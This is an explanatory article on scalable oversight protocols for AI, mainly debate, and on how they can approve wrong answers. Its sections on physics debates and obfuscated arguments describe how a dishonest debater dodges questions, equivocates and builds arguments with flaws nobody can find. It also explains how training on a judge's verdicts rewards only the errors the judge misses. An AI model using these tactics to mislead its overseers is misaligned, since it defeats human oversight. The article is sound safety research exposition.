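# Do oversight protocols certify correct outputs? How scalable oversight of AI reasoning can approve wrong answers

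## What does an oversight protocol check, and what would it mean to certify an answer?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, can supervise an AI system whose work the judge cannot fully check unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to train AI models well with limited human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have since proposed and tested several protocols, which are fixed sets of rules for who speaks or works when, what the judge sees, and how the judge reaches a verdict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

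A judge can follow every rule of an oversight protocol and still approve a wrong answer. The verification gap is the difference between a judge approving an output and the output being correct.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations with which physicists describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether those equations have a sound logical basis. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages. Five physicists examined the claim and declared themselves satisfied on November 10, although Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They could still reach a verdict because the proof also existed in Lean,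 a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. That version has around a million lines. The physicists relied on the computer to check the steps. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that they concentrated on whether the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones, and whether the code agreed with the prose. Their approval therefore depends on that comparison and the computer's check, and does not require anyone to have followed the whole argument.

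Most work has no formal version that a tool like Lean can check. Suppose an AI system has collected data, run the statistics and recommended a policy in a 200-page research report. No compiler can check whether the recommendation is sound. A reader with a week to spare cannot redo the work, but can sample the report, question its author or get help. Oversight protocols are organised ways of doing these three things.

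### Four protocols

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, and has to settle only the point where the exchange stops. The proposal depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also meant debate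 chiefly as a training method. After training, the system can answer without a debate, so a user may receive an answer that no opponent has challenged and no judge has assessed.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. One AI system argues for one answer, and the judge questions it and then decides. Researchers use consultancy mostly as a comparison for debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind today's chatbots, argue for the wrong answer half the time. They concede that this makes consultancy easy to beat. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. They also cite an earlier finding by Michael and colleagues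 that human consultants who misled human judges often did so by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts from the question instead of the answer. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, answers those with AI help, and combines the answers. For the research report, the easier questions might be whether the data exist, whether the statistical test suits them, and whether the recommendation follows from the result. The combined answer becomes a training signal for the model, and the improved model then helps with the parts of harder questions. No one has to grasp the whole problem, but someone has to split the question and combine the answers correctly, and either step can go wrong.

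Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues in the same year, gives human evaluators AI assistants. A reward model predicts how a person would score an output, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train another system. In the recursive version, people first train assistants on tasks they can score themselves, such as checking whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. They then use those assistants to evaluate the work of a more capable system, which can help evaluate the next one, and so on. At later stages, people judge the work partly through the assistants' account of it.

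Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate differ a good deal in who does what, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes each as using AI capabilities to amplify the signal from human judgment. Any error in that signal can be amplified too.

### Obeying the rules, judging the steps, being right

When someone says that an answer "passed" a protocol, they may mean that everyone followed the rules, meaning that the debaters kept to their turns and the judge followed the instructions. They may also mean that the judge correctly assessed each point raised, or that the answer is true. It is easy to infer the second from the first and the third from the second, but a judge can follow the instructions and still misjudge a point, or assess every point raised correctly and still approve a wrong answer.

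A small example from Zhang and colleagues shows why. An LLM draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet and draws from the list at random. For each requirement drawn, the organiser asks the LLM for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the schedule is rejected. Suppose the list has 100 requirements and exactly one fails: Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser has time for 20 draws. The chance that none of them picks the failed requirement is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. So in roughly four runs out of five, the schedule passes despite the conflict, even though the LLM answers every question truthfully and the organiser makes every comparison correctly.

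The organiser might also draw Lee's sessions and misread the times. The review would still have followed its rules, because the draw was random and the organiser asked for the right records, but one of its steps would be wrong. An organiser who misreads half the entries may still approve a schedule that happens to be fine, so neither correct steps nor a correct result guarantees the other.

Political philosophy has a vocabulary for this. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), speaks of perfect procedural justice where an independent standard tells us which outcome is right and the procedure is sure to produce it. His example is dividing a cake: if the person who cuts it must take the last slice, that person will cut equal slices. A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. Here too an independent standard exists, since the defendant either committed the crime or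 did not, but no one knows how to write rules of evidence that always lead to the right verdict. A court can follow the law at every point and convict an innocent person, and nobody in the room need have behaved badly. (Rawls sets both apart from fair gambling, where no standard exists beyond the fairness of the game and any outcome of honest play is as just as any other.)

An oversight protocol is like a criminal trial, which can be run properly and still reach the wrong verdict. Whether Lee's sessions overlap doesn't depend on how well the review went. We could infer that the winner of a properly run debate is right only if the procedure guaranteed a correct result, as cutting a cake guarantees fair shares when the person who cuts it takes the last piece.

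An oversight protocol can be useful without being perfect. People accept court verdicts even though courts sometimes make mistakes, and a protocol that seldom approved a wrong answer would be worth having. It therefore matters how often a protocol approves wrong answers, and which ones.

### Soundness, completeness and false acceptance

Completeness and soundness are terms from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science from the 1980s that studies how a weak verifier can test the claims of a far more powerful prover. A protocol has completeness if an honest defender of a correct claim can get it accepted. It has soundness if the judge rejects a wrong claim with high probability, whatever its defender does. Soundness is demanding because it covers every strategy a defender might find, including ones that nobody has thought of. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong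 outputs that the judge approves.

Zhang and colleagues use these parts to define certification. They call a review (δ, γ)-certified if known bounds guarantee that it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least 1 − γ. The bounds have to come from knowledge of the task. For a schedule with *J* requirements, checking one requirement at random passes a bad schedule with probability at most 1 − 1/*J*. If the organiser carries out a check correctly only with probability *c*, the bound weakens to 1 − *c*/*J*. The organiser multiplies the bounds for successive passed checks and may accept once the product is δ or less.

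With 100 requirements, an organiser who makes no mistakes, and a target of δ = 5%, this takes 299 passed checks. If the organiser gets only nine in ten comparisons right, it takes 332. Anyone with time for 299 comparisons would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once. Random checking saves work only when a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks, and a schedule with a single clash fails only one in 100. A long proof or report with a single bad step may also fail very few of its possible checks.

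Suppose measurements show that a protocol's judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. How far a user should trust an accepted answer also depends on what share of the submitted answers were right. The following table shows this for 1,000 submitted answers in two invented cases.

| Share of submitted answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
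|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 of 600 | 80 of 400 | about 12% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | about 65% |

The judge, the rules and both error rates are the same in the two rows. In both, approval raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 4.75 (95% divided by 20%). But an approved answer is very probably right in the upper row and probably wrong in the lower one. To hold wrong answers to 5% of those accepted, the protocol would need a false acceptance rate of 7.5% in the upper case and about 0.6% in the lower. The lower row is more troubling for oversight because we would expect few right answers to questions at the edge of a system's ability, where a judge most needs help.

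The same arithmetic applies to protocols with proven bounds. A protocol that accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 95% of true ones does not guarantee that 95% of approved claims are true. If only a tenth of the submitted claims are true, nearly a third of the approved ones may be false. Zhang and colleagues warn that the running total of evidence in their protocol is not a probability that the claim is true.

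A protocol's false acceptance rate varies with both the judge and the system under review. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but gave mixed results for weaker AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which every protocol tested succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

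An average false acceptance rate also doesn't show whether a judge misses the same errors every time. A rate of 20% might mean that each wrong answer has a one in five chance of being accepted, or that the judge always catches four fifths of wrong answers and always misses the rest. Both protocols would have the same average on a test set, but soundness limits the chance of acceptance for each false claim separately, so the second protocol has no soundness against the errors its judge always misses.

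### How a wrong answer gets approved

A wrong answer can reach approval by four routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest way for a wrong answer to be approved is that nobody finds the error. This happened with Lee's double booking, and it can happen with a bad line in a long proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which two others relied. Errors can stay hidden by chance or for lack of time, but a debater can also build an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

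Sometimes the opponent names the bad step, but the defender has a smooth reply and the judge sides with the defender. Searching harder for errors doesn't help in this case, because the judge has already been shown the error. Irving and colleagues noted from the start that a flaw may be too subtle for a human to detect, and that pointing it out may require further argument, which can have flaws of its own. Help from a model can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which explanations from an LLM made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

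An output can also answer a different question from the one meant, even when every step is valid. The Yang–Mills committee came to regard this as the real difficulty. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

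In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected that OpenAI's model had proved only "weak existence", which the official statement of the prize problem expressly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. Woit and the committee could both be right, because the committee's tests concern whether the object in the proof is Yang–Mills theory, not whether proving its weak existence is enough to solve the prize problem. Rerunning the million lines of code would not help resolve the disagreement.

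Smaller versions of the same mismatch are common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, looked at the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, as Xena notes, but a reader who sees a paper together with a successful machine check will naturally assume the check covers the paper.

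Training a model on a judge's verdicts can also reinforce wrong answers, because a wrong answer that the judge approves earns the same reward as a right one. When Kenton and colleagues let a consultant choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. They warn that training on such verdicts risks amplifying the consultant's mistakes. They found this risk smaller in debate, where judges more often resisted a debater who had chosen the wrong answer.

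The judge in the earlier example always catches four fifths of wrong answers and always misses the rest. Before training, the false acceptance rate is 20%. Training then teaches the model to stop giving the wrong answers the judge catches, because they lower its reward, but not the ones the judge misses. If training succeeds completely, the judge misses every wrong answer that remains, so the false acceptance rate rises to 100% even though the judge and its rules haven't changed.

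## How can a wrong argument survive a debate in which both sides follow the rules?

In a debate, if Alice defends a wrong answer, Bob wins by showing the judge what is wrong with it. Since Bob is as capable as Alice, the judge can rely on him to search for errors instead of searching alone. Irving and colleagues argue for debate by comparing the kinds of task people can supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. They can't make a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can tell when it does one well. With harder tasks, they need help to tell a good answer from a bad one, and debate is meant to provide it.

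### One path through the argument

Suppose an AI system has written a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what all the words mean. If Alice loses there, she can't move on to another lemma, because she said this was the first mistake.

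A judge who has read only one page out of thousands can still draw a conclusion about the rest, because each debater was free to steer the dispute towards the weakest point in the other's case. If Alice could find nothing worse than Lemma 23.8, and that lemma holds up, the proof is probably sound. This inference holds only if Alice would have found something worse had it existed. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, likewise told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a win in a single transcript is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised the criticisms that mattered.

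### A game of "there exists" and "for all"

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem, and a coin game illustrates how its proof works. Two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. Alice moves first and claims that she can force a win with five coins. This means that *there exists* a first move for Alice such that *for all* replies by Bob *there exists* a second move with which Alice takes the last coin.

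The judge could test this by listing every possible game, but it is easier to let Alice and Bob play. Alice takes two coins, leaving three. If Bob takes one, she takes two, and if he takes two, she takes one. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who takes the last coin. With six coins the claim is false, and Bob can prove it in play by leaving three coins after Alice's first move, whatever she takes. When both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true.

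The theorem extends this to a very large class of problems. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. The memory may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A standard result in complexity theory says that we can rewrite any question *q* in PSPACE as a claim of the same form as Alice's:

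∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for all", and H is a final check that runs in polynomial time. The number of moves is also polynomial. Alice makes the "there exists" choices, Bob makes the "for all" choices, and the judge runs H. Alice has a winning reply to every move Bob can make if the answer to the question is yes, and Bob has one to every move Alice can make if it is no. So debate with optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, with a judge who only has to run H.

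Without Bob, the judge could settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she claims 15 between 1 and 50 and 11 between 51 and 100. The second figure should be 10, so Bob challenges it and she has to split that range too. Each time she splits a wrong total, at least one of the two new counts must also be wrong. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime, and the judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13. If the limit were a 1 followed by 200 zeros, the debate would take about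 665 splits, and the judge would have more additions to check but still only one number to test.

### What perfect play requires

Suppose Alice claims that the first player can win with six coins, which is false. She takes one. Bob carelessly takes one too, leaving four. Alice takes one more, so Bob faces three coins and can't win. Alice has won with a false claim, even though every move was legal and the judge counted correctly.

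Bob could master this game in a minute. But a game of 200 moves with two options at each move can be played in about 10⁶⁰ ways, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE nobody knows how to find the winning moves without an astronomical amount of computation. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) specify that the honest debater must be able to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In the debate about primes, Bob needs the exact count for each half before he knows which half to challenge.

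Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and didn't expect any system that people could train in practice to solve all of PSPACE. In *Debate update*, a post from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano recall hoping instead that a trained model might have clever ways of representing a problem that let it find the weak point without brute-force calculation. The model could then break down just that part for the judge.

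Chance causes a separate difficulty, even for perfect players. Suppose each step of a simulation includes a coin toss, and Alice reports a run of 100 heads. Bob can challenge any single toss, but heads is a possible result for each one, even though the whole run has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. In this case Bob could point to the streak. Irving and colleagues doubted that such an obvious sign always exists, and they left open how a debate should handle random simulations.

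### The first experiment

The 2018 paper also contains a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, which made the problem simple enough for nearly perfect play. Two programs saw an image hidden from the judge. The honest program argued for the digit in the image, and the liar argued for another digit. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total, and could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. The judge was a neural network that the researchers had already trained to recognise digits from a few random pen-stroke pixels. The debaters, which had no training, chose each pixel by searching through 10,000 possible continuations and checking how the judge would respond.

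In one version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two digits. In the other, the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

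Debate helped the judge in both versions, and it helped far more when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit. That version was a strict test for the honest debater, because the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits on each image and counted an honest win only if all nine failed.

With six pixels, the committed liar still won on about 11% of the images, although every pixel it revealed was genuine. These wins were concentrated on a few digits. The judge was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably responsible. An honest player could have refuted "8" by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink.

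The experiment showed that a well-informed opponent can make a poorly informed judge more accurate. Six pixels are easy to search, so it could not show what happens when an argument is too large for the opponent to search. It also did not involve training by debate. Kovařík tried that the following year with an image classifier, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). Irving and colleagues also had people play a similar game informally, with a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters could say what they liked about the photograph but reveal only one pixel each, and lying turned out to be extremely difficult.

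### Debates about physics

Lying about physics was much easier. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they held at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who knew the physics argued before judges who didn't, one defending the right answer to a short, tricky problem and the other a wrong one. A typical problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.) The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

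At first the debaters simply exchanged short messages. This didn't work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debaters avoided answering questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, and the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question in return. The judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

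The researchers therefore had each debater state a few brief claims and object to the other's. The next round dealt with only one of those objections, and whoever won the final round won the debate. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely, and the dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the claim under attack.

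Cross-examination was introduced to solve this problem. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, for example by asking whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy was saved before the later attacks on the argument, so it can't tailor its answer to them. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks the claim that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back to the earlier point and replayed the debate from there whenever an answer was surprising.

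If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano list several other tactics and the rules they adopted against them.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Make claims that are each true but together suggest something false | The debaters can argue separately about which answer the claims support |
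| Return to the same question again and again, so that the debate never ends | A debater pays part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Say 99.99% when the honest figure is 98%, and look better 98% of the time | The score depends on the stated probabilities, so a confident mistake is expensive |

Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater can make several payments on the way to the mistake, because she gets them back by winning. A dishonest debater who pays to attack a sound argument finds no mistake and never gets the payment back. The payments favor the honest debater only if she knows where the mistake is.

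### A flaw that neither side can find

In one of the 2019 debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

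This was an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers, and a small number shows how such an argument works. Alice wants the judge to believe that 8,051 is prime, although it is 83 × 97. A number that isn't prime has a divisor above 1 that is no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 is just under 90. So Alice argues that no number from 2 to 29 divides 8,051, no number from 30 to 59 does, and no number from 60 to 89 does. If all three sub-claims were true, 8,051 would be prime, but the third is false. Bob soon finds 83, directs the debate to that sub-claim and wins.

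Now take a 617-digit number that is the product of two enormous primes. Bob can still show quickly that it isn't prime. When *N* is a prime other than 2, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by *N* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, and the calculation shows this without revealing its factors, 83 and 97. A computer can do the same calculation for a 617-digit number almost instantly. But nobody knows a practical method for factoring numbers of this size, and much of the encryption on the internet has long relied on that.

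Alice divides the possible divisors into 100 ranges, chosen so that the smaller factor is equally likely to lie in any of them. For each range, she claims that it contains no divisor. Only one of these sub-claims is false. Both debaters know that her conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which sub-claim is false. If Bob picks one at random to challenge, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the debate turns to a true statement and Alice wins.

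Bob's chance of finding the error is actually lower than 1%. Each range still contains far too many numbers to check one by one, so Alice has to split the sub-claim that Bob picks. If she splits it into another 100, the chance that he picks the part with the error both times is 1 in 10,000.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct an obfuscated argument using ordinary logic, without cryptography. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. One of the two is therefore always false, but a person who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which leaves one false claim among four, then one among eight. After seven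 rounds she is making 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

### Why the judge can't just reject such arguments

A judge might make it a rule to reject any long argument that depends on every one of its steps. That would stop Alice, but also many honest debaters. An honest argument may need 100 sub-claims too, and a dishonest opponent can object, just as Bob did, that one of them is false but he can't tell which. In both debates the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who can't name a flaw.

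Suppose a judge faces 1,000 honest arguments and 1,000 obfuscated ones. Each argument has 100 sub-claims, and each obfuscated argument has one false sub-claim. The judge checks one random sub-claim per argument and always assesses it correctly. All the honest arguments pass, and so do 990 of the obfuscated ones, so an argument that passes has a 50.3% chance of being honest, compared with 50% before the check. If the judge accepts every argument that passes, the false acceptance rate is 99% and the protocol has almost no soundness. Rejecting all 2,000 would keep out every wrong conclusion, but the protocol would lose completeness because honest debaters could no longer win with correct claims.

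Random checks work much better on arguments that can survive a few errors than on those that a single error can invalidate. If an argument's conclusion fails only when at least 30 of its 100 sub-claims are false, ten random checks will expose a wrong conclusion about 97% of the time.

The judge can also ask whether the opponent should have been able to find a flaw. Bob clearly should be able to find a divisor of 8,051, so his failure to name one would count heavily in Alice's favour. For the 617-digit number, Bob can point out that nobody knows how to find factors of that size, so his failure to produce one isn't evidence for Alice's claim. He can add that the proof behind his own test is short and that a mistake in it would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano accept that these arguments could probably persuade a judge, and they don't think the prime number example would defeat debate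 in practice. They are more worried about subjects in which the judge has no sense of which arguments are easy to check.

Barnes and Christiano believed that for every physics problem they were studying, they could build an obfuscated argument that nobody could tell apart from an honest one. When they compared the two kinds, some honest arguments already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters barely disagreed about the most detailed claims, at most 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

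Their evidence is suggestive at best. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that a dishonest debater can do this at will. They had constructed a number of these arguments, reviewed them and found them convincing. She also thought that she might sense something was wrong in mechanics, which she knew well, but would have no idea in quantum physics. Irving and others had already recognized in theory that the best play might be too hard to compute. The physics debates gave further reason to think that a dishonest debater can deliberately create such situations in plain language.

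If that is right, debate can certify far less than the 2018 theorem suggests. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a polynomial-length proof that a judge using random checks can verify in polynomial time. Debate then adds little, because each side could write out its full argument and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every line. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem to limit amplification.

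### Steps an AI can judge and steps a person can judge

An argument that is short and easy for an AI system may be enormous when written out for a human judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) distinguishes computations in which the AI can judge every step from those in which a person can. If the AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, and each takes another 1,000 steps to spell out for a person, the version a person can judge has a million steps.

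Debate is meant to avoid writing out all million steps of an argument. Alice writes down 1,000 steps, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. She spells out that step in 1,000 smaller ones, Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. But some steps may have answers that neither AI knows, and Alice can fill those in with confident guesses. If one guess is wrong and Bob can't tell which, he has to make her spell out all 1,000 steps, which means writing the million smaller steps after all.

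Limiting debaters to human-judgeable steps from the start could make their arguments impractically long. In theory, a human-judgeable version should always exist and be only polynomially longer than the AI's own argument, because human judgment is a kind of computation, and computer scientists generally expect one kind of computer to be able to imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But "polynomially longer" can mean the hundredth power, as Brown-Cohen and Irving point out. At that rate, a ten-step argument would grow to 10^100 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

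Human experts face a mild form of this problem. A physicist can often be rightly 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check line by line. The physicist relies on concepts that took years to learn and on a feel for which approaches tend to work.

A trained model may rely heavily on rules of thumb that it can't justify. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. But neither debater would remember those results, because training leaves a model with the habit of using the rule and no record of the evidence for it. An honest debater can therefore know the right answer and still have no argument for it that the judge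 can check. Her opponent can give a long, plausible argument for the wrong answer, with a flaw that she can't find.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2025, set out what it would take to argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. A solution to obfuscated arguments was among the parts still missing. In June 2025, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, introduced a protocol designed to provide that solution.

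## Can a better-designed protocol guarantee that wrong answers are caught?

The 2018 theorem about debate assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Obfuscated arguments are one way debate can fail when they don't. Since 2023, computer scientists have designed protocols for AI systems with limited computing power. Five of these protocols have proofs that they catch wrong answers, each under its own conditions.

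### What the theorems count as a wrong answer

All five designs treat human judgment as an oracle, a computer science term for a source that gives every question a fixed yes-or-no answer but whose inner workings nobody can examine. A set of instructions specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare these instructions to a plan in ordinary language.

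Suppose a model drafts a contract with 300 clauses. The instructions for checking it are to ask a lawyer whether each clause is acceptable, and to approve the contract if she says yes to all of them. In the theorems, the contract counts as correct if following these instructions in full would lead to approval. A bad contract can therefore count as correct if the lawyer misreads clause 40, or if the instructions don't include asking whether clauses 12 and 200 contradict each other.

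The theorems therefore compare a full review, which would take far too long, with a short one that uses AI help. They can guarantee that the short review very probably reaches the verdict the full review would have reached, but not that this verdict is right.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, prevents obfuscated arguments by making Alice carry out all the agreed instructions and write down the result of every step. Bob reads the record and names a step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the oracle. For the contract, Alice writes down what the lawyer would say about each of the 300 clauses. If Bob disputes her entry for clause 212, the lawyer has to read only that clause.

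If every entry is right, Alice wins whichever one Bob names. If her final result is wrong, at least one entry must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the record himself. He needs about as much computing power as it takes to follow the instructions once, even if Alice has far more. The 2023 paper also covers steps that depend on chance, which Irving and colleagues had left unresolved, as long as small errors in the probabilities of single steps can't add up to a very different result.

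Under these rules, Alice can no longer pass off the product of two enormous primes as a prime, because she has to write out a division for every candidate divisor instead of asserting that some range of numbers contains none. A 617-digit number has around 10³⁰⁸ candidates.

Honest debaters also have to write everything out in steps small enough for a person to follow. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The protocol also doesn't help a debater who knows the right answer but can't explain her reasons in steps that a person can judge.

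### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice go back to making large claims and filling in the details only where someone asks. It instead changes Bob's job from finding the false sub-claim to estimating how likely the sub-claims are to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are inaccurate.

Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice then splits the question into sub-claims, and Bob makes a forecast for all of them together. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits it in the next round. They continue until a sub-claim is simple enough for the human judge to answer, and that answer shows how far off Bob was. In the earlier rounds, Alice scores points when Bob's new forecast doesn't fit his previous one and she predicted the direction of the mismatch.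 She scores more for a larger mismatch, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number has no divisor in any of 100 ranges. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, but he doesn't know which range contains the divisor. He forecasts that exactly one of the 100 sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This forecast fits his view that Alice's conclusion is wrong, and it gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice needs to find a sub-claim where his forecast is badly wrong. Since she doesn't know where the divisor is either, she will almost certainly pick a true sub-claim, where Bob is off by one percentage point. If she splits that sub-claim into another 100 and picks again, he will be off by about a hundredth of a point, so she earns almost nothing. Alice therefore loses when neither debater can find the flaw, whereas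 in the older protocol Bob did.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend himself in this way against any strategy Alice uses. There are always forecasts that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, and Bob can produce them with not too much more computation than she uses. The bound on how much more contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. For the 100 ranges in the example it has 91 digits, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

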